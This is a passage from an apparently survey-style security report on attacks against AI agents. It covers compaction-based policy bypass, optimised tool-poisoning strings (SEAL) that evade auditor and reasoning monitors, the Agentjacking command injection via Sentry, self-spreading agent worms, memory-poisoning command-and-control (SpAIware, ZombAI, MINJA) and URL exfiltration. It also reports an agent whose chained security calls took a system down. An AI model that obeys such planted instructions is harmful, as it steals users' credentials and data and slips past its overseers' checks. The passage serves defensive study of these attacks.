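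Official standards are further behind. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the specific agent when the user gives consent and making the agent prove its identity before it receives a token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, now lists the proposal as no longer active. In April 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) noted that existing specifications still lacked a consistent way to represent who acts for whom. A July draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tries to combine several extensions, including one for recording evidence of the user's consent.

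Short token lifetimes and narrow scopes are easier to introduce because OAuth already supports them. A token that expires in minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it a week later, but a short lifetime protects less against a hijacked agent, which acts while the token is valid. A narrow scope helps in both cases. If the developer in the GitHub demonstration had given the agent a token for the public repository only, the planted issue would not have exposed any private data.

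### The current rules of the Model Context Protocol

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, turns several of these ideas into rules. Its *Authorization* (2026) leaves authorisation optional, but sets requirements for servers that use it over the web. The client must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. A server that needs to contact another service must get a separate token for it and must not pass on the client's. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived tokens.

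Clients should ask only for the scopes they need. If an agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and list the missing scopes. The client can then request a broader token, which is called step-up authorisation. The new request includes the scopes from earlier ones so the agent keeps permissions it may still need. An agent's authority can therefore grow over a long task. A planted instruction can also trigger a step-up request, and the user's consent may then be the last obstacle to the attack.

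These rules mostly deal with tokens that end up in the wrong place. The protocol also uses "confused deputy" narrowly, to describe an attacker who exploits a server standing between a client and another service, and who uses stolen authorisation codes to get tokens without the user's consent. In the GitHub demonstration, the right client sent the right token to the right server, so no request would have broken the binding rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that the revision applies established OAuth practice and adds no fundamentally new concepts. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a post by the security vendor Tigera, points out that agent identity, delegation and authorisation of individual requests remain outside the specification.

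Companies can also use an extension that lets administrators decide centrally which servers employees' agents may reach. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that the extension was stable and presented it as a way to end repeated consent prompts. Central control should reduce the number of forgotten connections like the old test application at Microsoft. But employees who see fewer prompts also have fewer chances to notice a connection they didn't want.

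### When a summary replaces the user's words

Even a well-chosen scope is usually broader than the task. A banking agent needs the right to make payments, but on most days its user wants to pay only one or two people. Some defences therefore derive narrower limits from each request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy stating which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Separate software blocks any tool call outside the policy. The model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside text, so a hostile email shouldn't be able to affect the policy.

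*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) describes a way around this. When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the agent's software performs compaction: a model summarises the earlier exchanges, and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, insert that summary as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. A system like Progent reads the latest user message to learn what the user wants, so after compaction it reads text written by a model, which can include material from an attacker.

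In the researchers' example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the new policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

In 16 of 30 test sessions, a summary in the user's position led to a policy that named the attacker's account. The same summaries never had this effect when the researchers presented them as tool results. Earlier work on role confusion found that models can misjudge who is speaking even when the markers are correct, but in these 16 sessions the summary was wrongly marked as coming from the user.

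When the attacker planted an instruction, two recent OpenAI models flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. So the researchers replaced the instruction with plain data. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said, which listed the attacker's account instead. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when an older model wrote the policy and 59% when a newer one did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. An agent acting on the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

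Fei and colleagues also proved that better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it. Let *p* be the probability that it permits payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *q* the probability for a forged one. Then *p* − *q* ≤ *TV*, where *TV* (the total variation distance) measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 when they are indistinguishable to 1 when they can always be told apart. If an attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, *TV* is 0, and a system that accepts 80% of genuine notices also accepts 80% of forgeries.

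Their remedy is to keep the user's words away from the summariser. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives, and gives the model that writes the policy only the complete set of tagged messages, in their original order. The agent still reads the summary. If a tag or a message is missing, the policy permits nothing. In 40 sessions under attack, this reduced completed attacks from seven to none and increased completed user tasks from nine to 13.

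The researchers tested their remedy on replayed benchmark sessions, not in a commercial product. They had also changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas it normally writes one at the start of a session and keeps it. A later summary can't affect a fixed policy, but in their tests the agent completed only 12% of second tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 68% with the changed version.

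In a related change, OpenAI has had the reviewer that checks Codex's actions treat summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's, since 15 October 2026. When the researchers added a payment request falsely attributed to the user to saved summaries, the reviewer approved the attacker's payment in five of 33 trials before the change and in none after it. However, the researchers' own version of this rule accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could write to, while the tagged version rejected them.

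Neither approach helps if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account is in the notice. The user has then authorised the agent to take the account number from the notice, so the software would have to verify that the landlord sent the notice.

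## How do model decisions and tool calls carry an attack from one system to another?

When a model calls a tool, it picks the tool and fills in the arguments (the details the tool needs, such as an account number or a command), and other software executes the call. An attacker can therefore plant text in one system and cause an action in another by influencing which tool the model picks or which arguments it fills in.

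*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their chat apps. The user asks the agent to read the last ten lines of a log file and judge the system's health. The agent reads them with a tool that runs commands. The lines include an instruction, presented as an urgent security check, to download a script from the attacker's server and run it without telling the user. The agent follows the instruction in its next call to the same tool.

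In conventional lateral movement, an attacker needs a network route and a working credential for each hop. An agent usually has both already, and it can also link systems that have no direct connection. For example, a company may keep its public website separate from its developers' computers, but a coding agent connects the two if it reads the website's error reports and runs commands on a developer's computer.

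### Steering the choice of tool

Agents choose tools largely by their descriptions. Suppliers write these themselves in ordinary language, so they can attract more calls by making them more persuasive. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines the effect of ordinary sales copy and reviews earlier research on tool descriptions. In one of those earlier studies, the quality of the descriptions changed which of five equivalent MCP servers a model selected. In another, appealing descriptions made models prefer malicious tools, even when the prompt contained defensive instructions.

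A malicious tool receives whatever the model puts in its arguments, which for a translation tool could be a confidential document. The tool can also return text the attacker chose. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "tool squatting" for registering a tool deceptively or misrepresenting what it does. Attackers may also steer an agent towards a legitimate tool that is more powerful than the task requires. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that crafted input can lead agents to choose high-privilege tools over safer ones.

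### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

A tool description can also include instructions about when to use the tool, which attackers exploit in tool poisoning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAL* that a simple version of this attack often fails in long tasks. They disguised a malicious tool as a translator and wrote in its description that the agent should call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared in retrieved text. They then placed the string at different points in a 20-round task. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, almost never called the tool. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes did in early rounds but hardly ever later.

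The researchers suspected that the models stopped mentioning the string in their reasoning as the context grew. To test this, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, "Given the corrupted text". The small model then called the malicious tool at least about 90% of the time in every round.

An outside attacker can't write directly into the model's reasoning. SEAL instead searches for a string, *z*, that makes the model produce a chosen phrase itself. If the phrase consists of the tokens *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the search minimises

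−Σ log P(*pᵢ* | context containing *z*, *p*₁ … *pᵢ*₋₁) + λ · U(*z*)

The first term is small when the model is likely to write the phrase. U(*z*) measures how unnatural the string is by the model's estimate, and λ sets its weight. The search first finds a separate string for each of many simulated contexts. It then combines them into one, testing replacements token by token and keeping those that work better on average. The attacker can run the search on a small open model and use the resulting string against another.

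SEAL comes in two versions. In one, the attacker plants the string in outside content, such as a web page, and the tool is presented as a way to repair corrupted text. In the other, the string is in the tool's description, and the tool is presented as a way to resolve contradictions between sources.

Across seven kinds of task, the simple attack made Qwen-2.5-7B call the malicious tool in 4 of 52 runs, and the first version of SEAL did so in 39. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the simple attack worked in 38 of 52 runs and SEAL in 47. How much SEAL improves on the simple attack therefore depends heavily on the target model. Strings optimised on the small models also worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, especially those from the first version of SEAL. Success here means only that the agent called the tool. The attacker must also get the tool onto the agent's tool list and know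 roughly what kind of work the agent does.

A GPT-4o auditor that read the descriptions in advance caught five cruder attacks but missed both versions of SEAL, whose descriptions resemble ordinary advice on handling errors. A second monitor, based on GPT-5, read the agent's reasoning. In every kind of task, it missed at least two thirds of the successful attacks that used planted strings, and in one kind it also blocked half of the legitimate runs.

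Zhou and colleagues also mention earlier work in which one tool's poisoned description makes the agent misuse a different, harmless tool. The agent never calls the poisoned tool, so a defender who examines only the tools that ran may not find the cause.

### From one tool's result to another tool

An attacker doesn't need to supply a tool if an existing one returns text from outsiders. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an attack on Google Assistant that began with text planted in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the text made the assistant open Zoom and secretly livestream the user. The post classifies the step from calendar to Zoom as lateral movement.

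"Agentjacking", an attack that Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, goes from a public website to a developer's computer. It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website's developers put a key called a DSN in the page's code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. The key allows anyone to send reports but not to read them, so Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

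The attacker copies this key and sends Sentry a fake error. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the fake error contains a "Resolution" with a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own guidance. Nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors. The agent then fetches them, including the fake one, through Sentry's MCP server.

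The agent then treats the attacker's text as advice from a trusted monitoring tool and runs the command. The command downloads the attacker's package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and runs it on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. The package can read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials stored there and send them to the attacker, who can use them for a conventional intrusion.

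The agent is again a confused deputy. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet Security also found 2,388 organisations with a public key that accepts fake errors. The attack also requires a developer whose agent reads Sentry and can run commands, so fewer organisations are probably at real risk. Tenet's demonstration is good evidence that the attack path works. Tenet also argues that only a check while the agent is running can stop the attack, but it specialises in protecting agents, so it has a reason to dismiss other defences.

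Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry called it "technically not defensible", declined to fix the underlying cause and added a filter for one string. Sentry can't easily tell a fake crash from a real one as long as it accepts reports from any browser. It could perhaps remove the formatting that makes an outsider's text look like official guidance, but a model might follow plain text too. Support tickets and GitHub issues carry the same risk.

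Checking each call separately may also miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. *Taming OpenClaw* describes a case with no attacker. A user asked for a basic security check, and the agent made a series of calls that each seemed justified at the time. It changed firewall settings and stopped services until the whole system went down.

People who approve an agent's actions can make the same mistake. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants accepted 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional approval prompt. That number fell to 39 with a chronological log and 29 with a display organised around the consequences. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more information. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with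 the display (86%) than with the conventional prompt (92%).

### From one agent to another

When one agent's output becomes another's input, planted text can spread beyond the first agent's tools. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) with Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself to new machines, often without anyone clicking anything.

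Morris II was an email with three hidden purposes: to make the model play a role in which it would comply, copy the email's whole text into its output, and list private information from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant stored the email in a searchable database, as it did with all mail. When the user later asked for a draft, the assistant could retrieve the email and include its text and the private information in the draft. If the user sent the draft, the next recipient's assistant stored it, and the process could repeat.

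The researchers tested this in a laboratory on an assistant they had built, running mainly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took 100 emails from each of 20 Enron employees and added the worm to each collection. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, retrieval, copying and leaking all succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. They concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. In a separate test in which the assistant always retrieved the worm, it kept copying itself and extracting data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop, then became less reliable.

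The test conditions favoured the Morris II worm. The assistant read about a fifth of the employee's stored mail for every draft, whereas many real mailboxes hold thousands of messages. The worm also began with a paragraph about Enron, which made it more like the employees' other mail. Its text was visible in the draft, so a user who read the draft before sending it would probably have noticed it. The private information went to whoever the user was writing to, not to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one has spread through public email.

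Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network with a simulated group chat. An infected agent suggests that a newcomer add set-up steps to its own instruction file. If the newcomer hesitates, the infected agent can continue the conversation and try again. Once the newcomer adds the steps, it follows them the next time it starts and passes them on to other agents.

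In 2,250 trials with five models, the worm completed the full cycle 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5, and also depended on how the worm travelled.

| How the infected agent passed on the worm | Full cycles completed, all five models | Average length of chain, up to five hops |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Recommendation of a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 |
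| Instructions copied into a message | 55% | 3.0 |

Copied instructions weakened as each model reworded them, so a coordinator's directive could become a suggestion from a peer. A link or skill delivers the same text however many agents pass it on, which helps explain the longer chains. The chain tests appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model, so chains might be shorter with other models.

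Zhang and colleagues also used a calculation from epidemiology. Each infected agent causes a number of new infections per round equal to the number of agents it contacts multiplied by the success rate. With five contacts, this is 5 × 0.40 = 2 for the most resistant model and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the least. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and owners seldom clean up their agents. But the researchers assumed the five contacts and also assumed that all 40,000 or so active OpenClaw agents are equally connected, so the laboratory success rates are much stronger evidence than the forecast.

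Some agents passed on the worm even when they refused to run its harmful command. A defence that blocks only the command can therefore leave the agent able to spread the worm. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

Other worms travel in files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads between agent frameworks without human action. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through code repositories.

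Planted text can also spread within a single product that divides its work among several agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents. In their example, a tool result contains an instruction for the compliance agent to approve every request. That agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without checking again. The orchestrator never needs to see the original instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands in its input might find nothing.

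In Paul and Nandy's tests of three models from 2024, injections through tool results made an agent exceed its permitted role in up to 43% of attempts, and injections through messages between agents did so in up to 31%. These maximums from older models probably overstate the risk for a typical current system. Signing messages cryptographically cut the rate for messages between agents to 2.8%. However, a signature only verifies who sent a message, so signing alone may do less against an agent that was misled into passing on a false approval.

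An injection can reach many organisations without copying itself if their agents use the same source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to shared tools and skill marketplaces, and to agents that trust requests from other companies' agents by default. An organisation can therefore vet its own agents carefully and still be exposed through a service it doesn't own. But defences that reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together, according to research cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

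### When the attack only changes a decision

Some attacks use only actions that the agent is allowed to take. For example, a purchasing assistant is supposed to recommend suppliers, and an attacker may only want it to recommend a particular one.

Legitimate businesses already try to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that did this, from 31 companies, including a security vendor. Most were hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prepared prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button and weeks later chooses a cloud supplier on the assistant's advice. Microsoft compares the practice to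 manipulating search rankings. Its count covers attempts, not how many recommendations they changed, and success varied between assistants.

Sellers may not even need hidden instructions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tests shopping assistants with both fake system commands and familiar sales phrases, such as claims that an item is a bestseller or nearly sold out. A prompt injection filter would be unlikely to block those phrases, because they are ordinary advertising.

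Attackers also target approvals. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". The page's creators hid text telling AI ad checkers that a compliance team had already validated the content, and repeating the word "approved". Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. If one succeeded, access controls wouldn't stop it, because the checker is authorized to approve advertisements. The log would show an ordinary approval, and someone would have to recheck the advertisement to find the mistake.

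## How can an attacker stay in without installing anything?

When a session with an AI agent ends, its context window disappears, along with any text an attacker planted there, so an attacker who wants to influence the agent in later sessions needs persistence.

Conventional intruders keep their access by changing the system. They create a new account, add a scheduled task that restarts their program every night, or install an implant, which is hidden software that runs in the background and checks for commands. Midnight Blizzard created OAuth applications at Microsoft for the same purpose. Defenders know what to look for because each of these is a familiar kind of object that someone had to add.

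An attacker who works through an agent can leave a few sentences behind instead of a program. If the agent's own software puts those sentences back in the context window, the model may act on them again, using whatever credentials the agent has at the time. No new program runs on the machine, so a scan for malicious software will probably find nothing.

### Three places where text can wait

*The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes two forms of persistence by how the attacker's text gets back into the context window. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in a document, mailbox or calendar and does nothing until a search retrieves it. The Morris II worm persisted in stored email this way. The attacker doesn't have to change anything that belongs to the agent, but the text must rank above other documents each time to be retrieved.

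In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker's text is stored in long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" or Gemini's "saved information", which the software loads into every session whatever the user asks about. *The Promptware Kill Chain* concludes that this form of persistence guarantees reactivation. The text is always loaded, but the model may not follow it.

A product's "memory" can work either way. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared two agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. HERMES, from Nous Research, copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

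Coding agents add a third place, the instruction and configuration files that they read at start-up. Developers use these files to specify how to build and test a project, which tools to connect and which commands may run without approval. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent can edit a project's instruction file, the next session loads that file as a user message. This moves the attacker's text up the instruction hierarchy, from the level of a tool result to that of the user. The worm in *AgentWorm* spread through this kind of file.

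A changed configuration file can do more damage, because ordinary software applies it and the model can't refuse. One altered line might connect the attacker's tool or switch off a confirmation prompt. If the developer then shares the project, colleagues who copy it get the altered file too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* lists attacks from July and August 2025 that gained retrieval-independent persistence in the coding assistants GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. The attacks on Copilot and Cursor ended with the attacker's code running.

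### SpAIware and ZombAI

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves notes about the user with a memory tool and loads them into later conversations. In May 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could use prompt injection to plant false memories. OpenAI classified this as a model safety issue rather than a security issue and closed the report.

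Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the complete attack that Rehberger sent in reply in June. The user asked ChatGPT's Mac app to look at a hostile website. Text on the site made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory to send the user's conversations to the attacker. From then on, every new conversation began with that instruction in the context window, so the user never had to visit the website again. ChatGPT sent the user's words by putting them in the address of an invisible image that it loaded from the attacker's server.

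OpenAI's September 2024 fix for the Mac app only blocked the route for sending data to an attacker. ChatGPT's web version had checked the addresses of links and images since December 2023, but the Mac app had shipped without that protection. After the fix, a website could still make ChatGPT store memories of an attacker's choosing. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly and delete any suspicious or incorrect ones.

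The SpAIware instruction stayed the same after the attacker planted it. In a second demonstration, which Rehberger disclosed to OpenAI in early October 2024, the attacker used the planted memory to make ChatGPT fetch new instructions. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* calls a ChatGPT account under this kind of control a "ZombAI".

The infection began when the user had ChatGPT read a GitHub issue. Text in the issue made ChatGPT store a counter and a rule that, at the start of each new conversation, it should add one to the counter, open the GitHub issue with that number and follow the instructions there. Rehberger needed the counter because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had opened and would otherwise have reread the old instructions. GitHub was a convenient host because OpenAI's address check allowed it.

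Rehberger could then control the account by writing new issues. One changed the user's name in memory, and another made ChatGPT generate a picture of the user from the false memories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats this text-based command and control as the first case of its kind and identifies two requirements for it, persistence and an application that fetches untrusted text from the internet.

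A conventional implant can contact its controller at any hour, whereas ZombAI could do so only after the user started a conversation. But ZombAI was harder to block at the network, because ChatGPT opens web pages from OpenAI's servers. A company that inspected only its own traffic would probably not have seen the requests to GitHub. Rehberger recommended that OpenAI ask users before storing a memory and stop automatic tool calls once a conversation contains untrusted text.

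According to *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after using connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail. OpenAI also blocked it from opening an attacker's links if they came from memory. Radware found a way around both rules in September 2025. ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector, and a shared file could still make it write memories.

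Radware therefore planted a memory that contained no link. The memory instructed ChatGPT, before answering any message, to search the user's mailbox for an email with a certain subject and follow its instructions. The attacker could then put the links in that email. OpenAI fixed this on 16 December 2025.

OpenAI also uses a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, which can't see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that an attacker could still plant memories by posting text in the comment section of a blog or news site. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories, succeeding in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6.

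### Poisoning memory through ordinary use

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user of an agent can poison its memory for the others. The attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share a memory. Such an agent stores past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and retrieves the most similar records as examples when a new question arrives.

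Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's data when a doctor asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent writes this redirection as the first step of its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent keeps redirecting to B because it retrieves the earlier stored results as examples. Eventually, its memory contains normal questions about A followed by reasoning that leads to B, and the doctor's question closely matches those stored questions.

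The researchers tested MINJA on medical, shopping and general-knowledge agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents' memories began empty or with four genuine records, and the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions among 30 or 50 genuine ones. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and later repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% for patients in one medical database to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

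Filtering out the attack questions was difficult. A GPT-4o filter told to look for redirected patient data caught 131 of 135 attack questions on that database, but none on the shopping agent. When given a general warning about risk instead, the filter caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, but also flagged 34 of 50 genuine medical questions. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the attack unless the attacker took over someone's account.

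An attacker can plant false records of past successes in an agent's memory, which the agent may imitate when it meets a similar task. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked a data-analysis agent with a note that looked like ordinary project documentation. When the agent ran the code in the note, it built a memory of 110 records. One hundred described sound methods. The other ten used labels like "validated" and "safe" to recommend shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed.

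The researchers then sent the agent 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory. Each request triggered one search by keywords and another by meaning, and a record needed to rank highly in only one of them. These figures are limited evidence of harm because they count retrieved records, not unsafe actions. The attacker's code also supplied the 100 harmless records. In addition, an agent that runs code from a stranger's document already gives the attacker a conventional foothold.

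Dash and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, with 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES. They identified four ways text gets into an agent's memory: the text asks the agent to save it, the agent follows a standing rule to save whatever seems important, the software summarises a long session, or the agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that put the attacker's instruction in memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
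| Of those, share that influenced a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads what it saved into every session. The rates might differ with another model. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers placed the hostile text directly in the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

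Some of the attacks contained no instruction. In one example, a network guide states that re-entering a password at a certain address is standard procedure for staying connected. HERMES stored false facts like this in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.33%. Prompt injection filters often miss them because they look like useful information. The best of four filters caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a request to remember something, but only 43% of those without such signs.

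### When memory already holds genuine entries

Many of these tests began with little in memory, but an agent that has worked for months has plenty of genuine records to retrieve instead of the poisoned ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent that already held six genuine records, and the attack almost stopped working. Dong and colleagues had earlier varied the number of genuine questions, with mixed results.

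| Test of MINJA | Success with fewer genuine entries | Success with more |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 62% (none) | 6.67% (6) |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% (none) | 0% (6) |
| Dong and colleagues, patient records | 68.9% (25) | 31.1% (100) |
| Dong and colleagues, medications | 95.6% (25) | 88.9% (100) |
| Dong and colleagues, shopping | 98.9% (25) | 97.8% (100) |

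The number of entries alone can't explain why six mattered more than a hundred. Two of the six concerned the same patient as the attack, so they closely matched the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues also allowed the attacker only two questions instead of 15, and their agent compared questions letter by letter, not by meaning. When they allowed four attack questions and had the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, success rose again to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. With so few records in memory, retrieving ten left little out. Genuine entries seem to protect an agent mainly when they resemble the question more closely than the poisoned ones do.

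In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with five memory systems. They used a second model to improve hostile text in trial runs, added the text to one tool result, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. When all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

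In longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, the effect faded over time in four systems. It stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in the agent's context. But when the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 genuine conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero. They suggest the existing entries affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. Text can therefore persist for a very long time without depending on retrieval, but only if it gets into the part of memory that the software always loads.

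After those 50 conversations, Memora had the highest rate of any system, at 5.32% of later tasks. The rate per task is low, but in 45% of Memora's runs, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once after the session in which it first read the text.

### Removing a poisoned memory

After a conventional intrusion, defenders reset passwords, revoke tokens and reinstall software on the affected machines. None of this removes a poisoned memory. ChatGPT's memories belong to the user's account, so they reappear when the user signs in on a clean laptop. Restoring a machine from backup may also restore a local agent's memory files.

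Deleting the whole memory removes the poisoned entries, along with everything useful the agent had learned. It also fails if the source of those entries remains. For example, the agent can reread a hostile email that is still in the mailbox and store the same instruction again, and the results for memories that already held genuine entries suggest that an empty memory is the easiest to poison.

A defender who wants to remove only the poisoned entries has to find them. Reading the memory may expose an instruction to contact a strange website, but not a false fact about the office network. Automatic scoring can fail too. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each new entry for trustworthiness, with older entries losing trust over time. The system rejected all 23 candidate entries when it used GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, including 54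 that contained the attacker's instructions.

Recording each entry's provenance, or where it came from, would be more useful than judging how it reads, but Dash and colleagues note that current agents have no robust way to track provenance. The record would have to identify the session and document behind each entry, so that a defender who finds a hostile email can look up everything the agent stored after reading it.

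A defender would also need a record of which memory entries came from other entries. An agent that follows a poisoned memory may store an account of what it did, which then looks like an established practice. Yang and colleagues traced such copies in all five memory systems. In the tests with improved text and one kind of task, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries included at least one that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Deleting only the original entries would have left these in place.

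Srivastava and He propose that an agent cryptographically sign each record after completing a task and ignore records without a valid signature. They have not tested this. Signing should block records that an outsider's code writes straight into memory, but probably not MINJA, where the agent produces the false record itself and might sign it.

Summaries and skills are harder to clean because they mix genuine and hostile material. A defender may have to delete a summary and rebuild it from the sources that remain. HERMES revises its skills after using them, and Dash and colleagues warn that later steps can come to depend on a poisoned step, so removing the poisoned step may break the skill. Instruction files are easier to clean if the project keeps a history of changes, since a developer can restore an older version. But if the agent made the hostile change from the developer's account, the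 history may list the developer as its author.

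## How do generated outputs carry data out?

Planted text can get a model to find a secret, but the attacker can't see the answer on an employee's screen. The model's output can carry the secret out because other software acts on it. A chat window turns parts of the text into links and pictures, a mail service delivers the messages the model writes, and a browsing tool opens the addresses the model gives it.

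Many attacks carry data out in a web address. An address can include extra text after the site's name, such as search terms. The site receives the whole address with each request and usually logs it. If a model writes a link to the attacker's site with a password at the end, the attacker can read the password in the log once the user clicks. If the model puts the password in an image's address instead, the user doesn't have to click, because browsers normally load images as soon as they display a page. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes automatically loaded images as the "go-to" technique, and the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT used one.

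Other outputs can also carry data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison calls the ways a tool could leak data "almost limitless". Researchers have demonstrated all of the routes below, and Willison has collected most of them.

| What the model produces | How the data leaves | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|
| A link in an answer | The user clicks, and the attacker's site logs the address | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 |
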